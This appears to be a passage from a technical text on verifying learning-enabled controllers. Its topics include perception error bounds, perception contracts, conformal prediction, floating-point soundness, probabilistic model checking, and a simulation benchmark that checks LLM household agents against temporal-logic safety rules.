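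Docking is more sensitive to errors than safety is. If only the network's reading can be wrong and ε = 1, that reading may always be 1 too small. Each move then halves the cart's distance from 3, so the cart never reaches 3. For any ε below 1 it does dock, because every move is longer than 0.5 − 0.5ε. If the rule's reading can also be wrong, even the smallest error can make AF docked false. With ε = 0.1, a cart at 3.05 may get the reading 3 at every step and stay there forever.

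An engineer could fix this by lowering the rule's threshold from 3 to 3 − ε. The rule then never stops an undocked cart, and AF docked holds for every ε below 1. But the cart may now move when it is closer to the wall, so the bound on the next distance falls to 2.5 − 1.5ε, which is safe only up to ε = 1.

The shield min(u, x − 1) from the previous section has no margin. If its reading of x is too large by any amount, it allows some network to drive the cart into the wall.

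### Why "pedestrian ahead" is not a constraint on pixels

The cart's reading and its true distance are numbers in the same unit, so we can bound the difference between them. A camera image, by contrast, is a list of perhaps a million numbers, and nobody knows a formula that holds for exactly the lists that show a pedestrian. A dark coat and a light coat give very different values in the same pixels, and one step to the side changes which pixels show the coat.

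A solver can check a narrower property, *robustness*, which means that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the network's answer. This does not cover an image of a pedestrian in another street, because its pixels differ too much from those of the given image. We could also define "pedestrian" as whatever a second network recognizes as one, but then the proof would depend on the second network being right.

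Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects and spatial relations, not pixels. They recommend an explicit interface between perception and the rest of the controller. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", a detector should report its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty, and the place, time and conditions for which the answer is valid. If those conditions fail, it should report "unknown" so that other parts of the controller can respond.

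With such an interface, a requirement can relate the state of the world directly to the detector's output, for example "if a pedestrian is within 20 meters, the detector reports one". The proof then needs no description of the image, but someone has to show that the detector meets the requirement.

### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* is a requirement of this kind. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the contract must over-approximate the real perception component, at least in some range of environments, and the closed loop must stay within its safe set when the contract replaces that component. "The reading is within 1.5 of the true distance" meets the second condition for the cart.

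A contract can also depend on the state. If the cart moves, its next distance is 0.5x + 1 − 0.5e, which is at least 1 when e ≤ x. If x + e ≤ 3, the cart does not move. A reading can therefore safely exceed the true distance by up to x or 3 − x, whichever is greater. This tolerance is 10 at x = 10 and reaches its minimum of 1.5 at x = 1.5. A camera that is inaccurate at long distances may satisfy this contract even if it violates the simpler one. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) compares contracts to earlier work that computes the weakest assumptions about a learned component under which the whole system still meets its requirements.

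An SMT solver can check the second condition, but the first depends on how a camera and a network behave in the real world, so the evidence for it comes from data. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The resulting safety proofs are rigorous if the contract is correct, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this work gives no guarantee when visual conditions differ from those in the data.

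### Error bounds with a known probability

*Conformal prediction* turns measured errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose we record the largest reading error in each of 99 test runs and set ε to the 95th smallest. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is at most ε with probability at least 95%. If ε is no larger than 1.5, the cart completes the next run safely with probability at least 95%.

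The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does require the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If the test runs took place in daylight and the next one is in fog, the 95% no longer applies. It may also fail after a change to the controller, because the cart may then visit distances where the camera is less accurate. The 95% is an average over all the sets of test runs we might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. Zheng and colleagues suggest including such bounds, which can vary with the state, in interface specifications.

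Recording one error per run matters because if we had calibrated on single readings, each reading would have a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, and over ten readings those chances could add up to 50%.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about networks treat them as functions on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has, while in double precision it gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. If a computer rounds down in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add a unit's inputs in a different order each time, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

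Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network and still give bounds that the deployed network violates. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it still analyzes the real-valued network instead of the deployed one. They also built networks that behave differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested failed on these networks. These experiments show that the guarantee can fail in deployment, but they do not measure how often it fails for ordinary trained networks.

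Whether rounding matters for the cart depends on the size of the margin. Every move ends above 2.5 and a collision starts below 1, so an error of a millionth cannot cause a collision. But a cart that starts at 10 reaches exactly 3 on its third move. If rounding left it at 3.000001, it would need a fourth move to dock. AF docked would still be true, but the bounded formula AF³ docked would be false.

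One remedy for rounding error is to prove a requirement with some margin and bound the error separately. Another is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point. Szász and colleagues consider it promising because its rounding errors have a known bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding error in robustness proofs.

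### Retraining and changes of units

A proof about a network applies only to the weights the verifier analyzed. Retraining changes those weights, so at least the part of the proof about the network has to be redone.

Even with the right weights, the verified property may not be the intended one. Engineers state requirements in meters, but networks usually take rescaled inputs without units. If the cart's network received x/10 instead of x, the condition "x is above 3" would become "the input is above 0.3". Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, call the difficulty of connecting proofs about the two descriptions the *embedding gap*. They divide the proof into three parts:

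1. Any controller with a certain property, stated in ordinary units, makes the whole system safe.
2. Any network with a corresponding property of its rescaled inputs and outputs gives a controller with the first property.
3. The trained network has the second property.

Their example is a car on a straight road that is 6 meters wide, with a changing crosswind. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, a network receives the current reading r and the previous reading q, and changes the car's sideways velocity by c. If the car kept drifting at the same rate, its next reading would be about r + (r − q) = 2r − q. The required property is that c cancels this prediction to within 1.25:

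|c + 2r − q| < 1.25 whenever r and q are both within 3.25 of the center.

The sensor errors can shift the prediction by up to 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind can add 1. The car's next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 meters from the center, so the car is still on the road. Since the sensor adds at most 0.25, the next reading is within 3.25 meters of the center, and the same argument applies to the next step.

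The paper's tool, Vehicle, lets an engineer write this property once, in meters. It translates the property into queries for the solver Marabou, where the limit of 3.25 becomes 0.90625 because the network's inputs run from 0 to 1. It also produces a training objective and a version of the property for the proof assistant Agda, which the researchers used to prove the part about the car and the wind.

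Vehicle guards against retraining by storing a hash, a short code computed from the network file. If the file no longer matches the hash, Agda rejects the proof without running Marabou again. The hash cannot show that the hardware computes the same function as the mathematical network. Daggitt and colleagues assume real-valued networks and describe the mismatch with actual arithmetic as an open problem.

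Vehicle also inherits Marabou's restriction to linear constraints, and it rejects properties that combine "for every" with "there is", as some tests for must transitions do. The method needs a clear specification, so it does not easily extend to computer vision.

### What the environment model leaves out

The car's proof no longer applies if a gust shifts the wind speed by 2. Similarly, the cart's proof assumes that a move never carries it further than commanded. Suppose the floor slopes towards the wall, so that each move may overshoot by up to s. With perfect readings, the cart is safe up to s = 1.5. If the network and the rule both use readings that are off by up to ε, the next distance is above 2.5 − ε − s, so the cart is safe if

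ε + s ≤ 1.5.

One team might find a sensor error of 1 acceptable and another might find an overshoot of 1 acceptable, but the two together can cause a collision. The proof therefore has to include all the disturbances at once.

For a universal formula such as AG ¬collision, engineers can add every effect they consider possible, and the worst outcome is a false alarm. For EF docked, an added effect can produce a false proof. If the model includes a push towards the dock that never occurs on the real floor, docking may be possible only in the model. An uncertain effect can therefore add may transitions, but a must transition cannot depend on it. A model can also omit real behavior if it describes the system only at the moments when the controller takes a reading.

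Engineers cannot list everything that might happen to a machine, so a monitor should check the model's assumptions during operation. The cart's monitor could compare each actual move with the commanded one and stop the cart when the difference exceeds s. By then the cart has already made the unexpected move, so the margin has to be large enough to absorb at least one such move.

### When failure is possible but unlikely

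If a gust strong enough to cause a collision is possible, AG ¬collision is false, however rare such gusts are. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, make this objection to methods that only determine which states are reachable. Their method for aircraft collision avoidance calculates an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

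*Probabilistic CTL* (PCTL) can express such requirements. It replaces the quantifiers A and E with a limit on probability. For example,

P≥0.99 [F≤5 docked]

is true in a state if the cart docks within five moves with a probability of at least 0.99. The model is a *Markov chain*, a transition system with a probability for each step. The probability of docking within k moves is 1 in a docked state. In any other state it is 0 if k = 0, and otherwise it is the average, weighted by the step probabilities, of the successors' probabilities of docking within k − 1 moves.

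Suppose the slipping cart starts at 10 and each move slips with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The cart needs three successful moves to dock. It docks within three moves with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and within five with probability 0.991, so the formula is true. The probability that it eventually docks is 1, although AF docked is false. If slips are not independent, for instance because the floor has an icy patch, these figures are wrong.

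Engineers rarely know such probabilities exactly. An *interval Markov chain* instead gives each transition a range of probabilities. If the slip probability is between 0.05 and 0.2, the cart docks within five moves with a probability between 0.942 and 0.999. P≥0.9 [F≤5 docked] is therefore true, but the verdict for P≥0.99 [F≤5 docked] is unknown because 0.99 lies inside that range. An *interval Markov decision process* also includes choices that have no probabilities, and a checker uses the worst choice and the worst values in the ranges.

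Ranges also arise when an abstraction groups states in which a network behaves differently. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) study networks that choose actions at random. Such a network may brake with probability 0.6 in one state of a group and 0.9 in another. Their program uses mixed-integer linear programming to compute the range of probabilities for each action, and splits the group if the range is too wide. The result is an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

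The shape of the pieces strongly affects how many are needed. For one abstract state in a cruise-control task, the program needed 450 boxes or 334 octagons, but only 25 pieces when their sides followed the slopes of the network's decision boundaries.

Peper and Miao's team applies interval models to perception. They use test runs to estimate how often a camera-based component makes an error of a given size in each abstract state, and use the confidence intervals of these estimates as the model's probability ranges. The guarantee has two levels, for example "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs meet the requirement". The 95% reflects the limited data, and the 99% reflects the randomness of the system.

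For a new environment, they collect further runs and calculate, for each abstract state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. Their theorem covers taking the lowest of these probabilities, which is the most cautious way to combine them. In practice they use the median, because a state with little data can make the lowest value too small to be useful. The median can reveal that conditions have changed, but up to half of the states may have a lower value, and these may include the dangerous ones.

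### CTL on a tree of sampled runs

For robots controlled by large language models, even the ranges are usually unavailable. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, check CTL formulas on recorded behavior instead. Their framework evaluates household agents in simulation at three levels:

- It tests whether the model can translate safety rules from English into LTL.
- It checks the agent's high-level plans against LTL formulas.
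- It executes the agent's actions in the simulator AI2-THOR and checks the resulting runs.

At the third level, the agent attempts each task five times. The program merges the runs into a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge, and then checks formulas such as "a lit candle is never close to anything flammable". The test suite has 211 scenes. The results for some of the agents, as percentages of runs, are:

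| Agent | No violation | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.0 | 60.2 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.9 | 54.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5, with images | 67.8 | 54.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B, with images | 77.3 | 30.5 | 15.6 |

Gemma has the highest safety score in the table but reached the goal least often. On long tasks, 87.6% of its runs had no violation and only 4.8% reached the goal.

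High-level plans scored much better than executed runs. About 87% of the plans from GPT-5.5 and 88% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 were both successful and safe. The plans came from a different simulator with different tasks, so execution may not account for the whole gap. But some hazards appear only during execution. In one run, the agent opened an overhead cabinet while holding a wine bottle, and the bottle and cabinet collided.

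The tree saves time because the checker examines shared beginnings only once. For 100 runs, checking took 0.82 seconds with the tree and 18 seconds when an LTL checker examined each run separately. All the safety rules have LTL equivalents, so CTL's only advantage here is speed.

The violations are also useful as feedback. When Claude Opus 4.7 received them and could revise its actions up to three times, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points. Feedback from a language-model judge raised it by 5.2 points, and that judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. The comparison somewhat favors the formal checker, since its rules both supply the feedback and define what counts as safe.

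A tree of sampled runs is an under-approximation, because it contains only behavior that occurred. Its verdicts are therefore reliable in the opposite cases from those of the cart's abstract graph. If AG ¬collision is false on the tree, the agent caused a collision in the simulator. If it is true, that shows only that no sampled run contained one. For a rule such as "the stove is eventually turned off", even a violation can be inconclusive, because the recording may have ended before the agent turned the stove off.

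Five runs can miss even frequent failures. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of its runs, five independent runs will all be free of violations about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence takes 299 independent runs without a violation. Zhan and colleagues state that a pass is not a formal guarantee. They also decline to estimate probabilities from their samples, because an agent's behavior changes with the prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the model behind the interface. A pass therefore means the checker found no violation in those runs, with that version of the agent, in that simulator.
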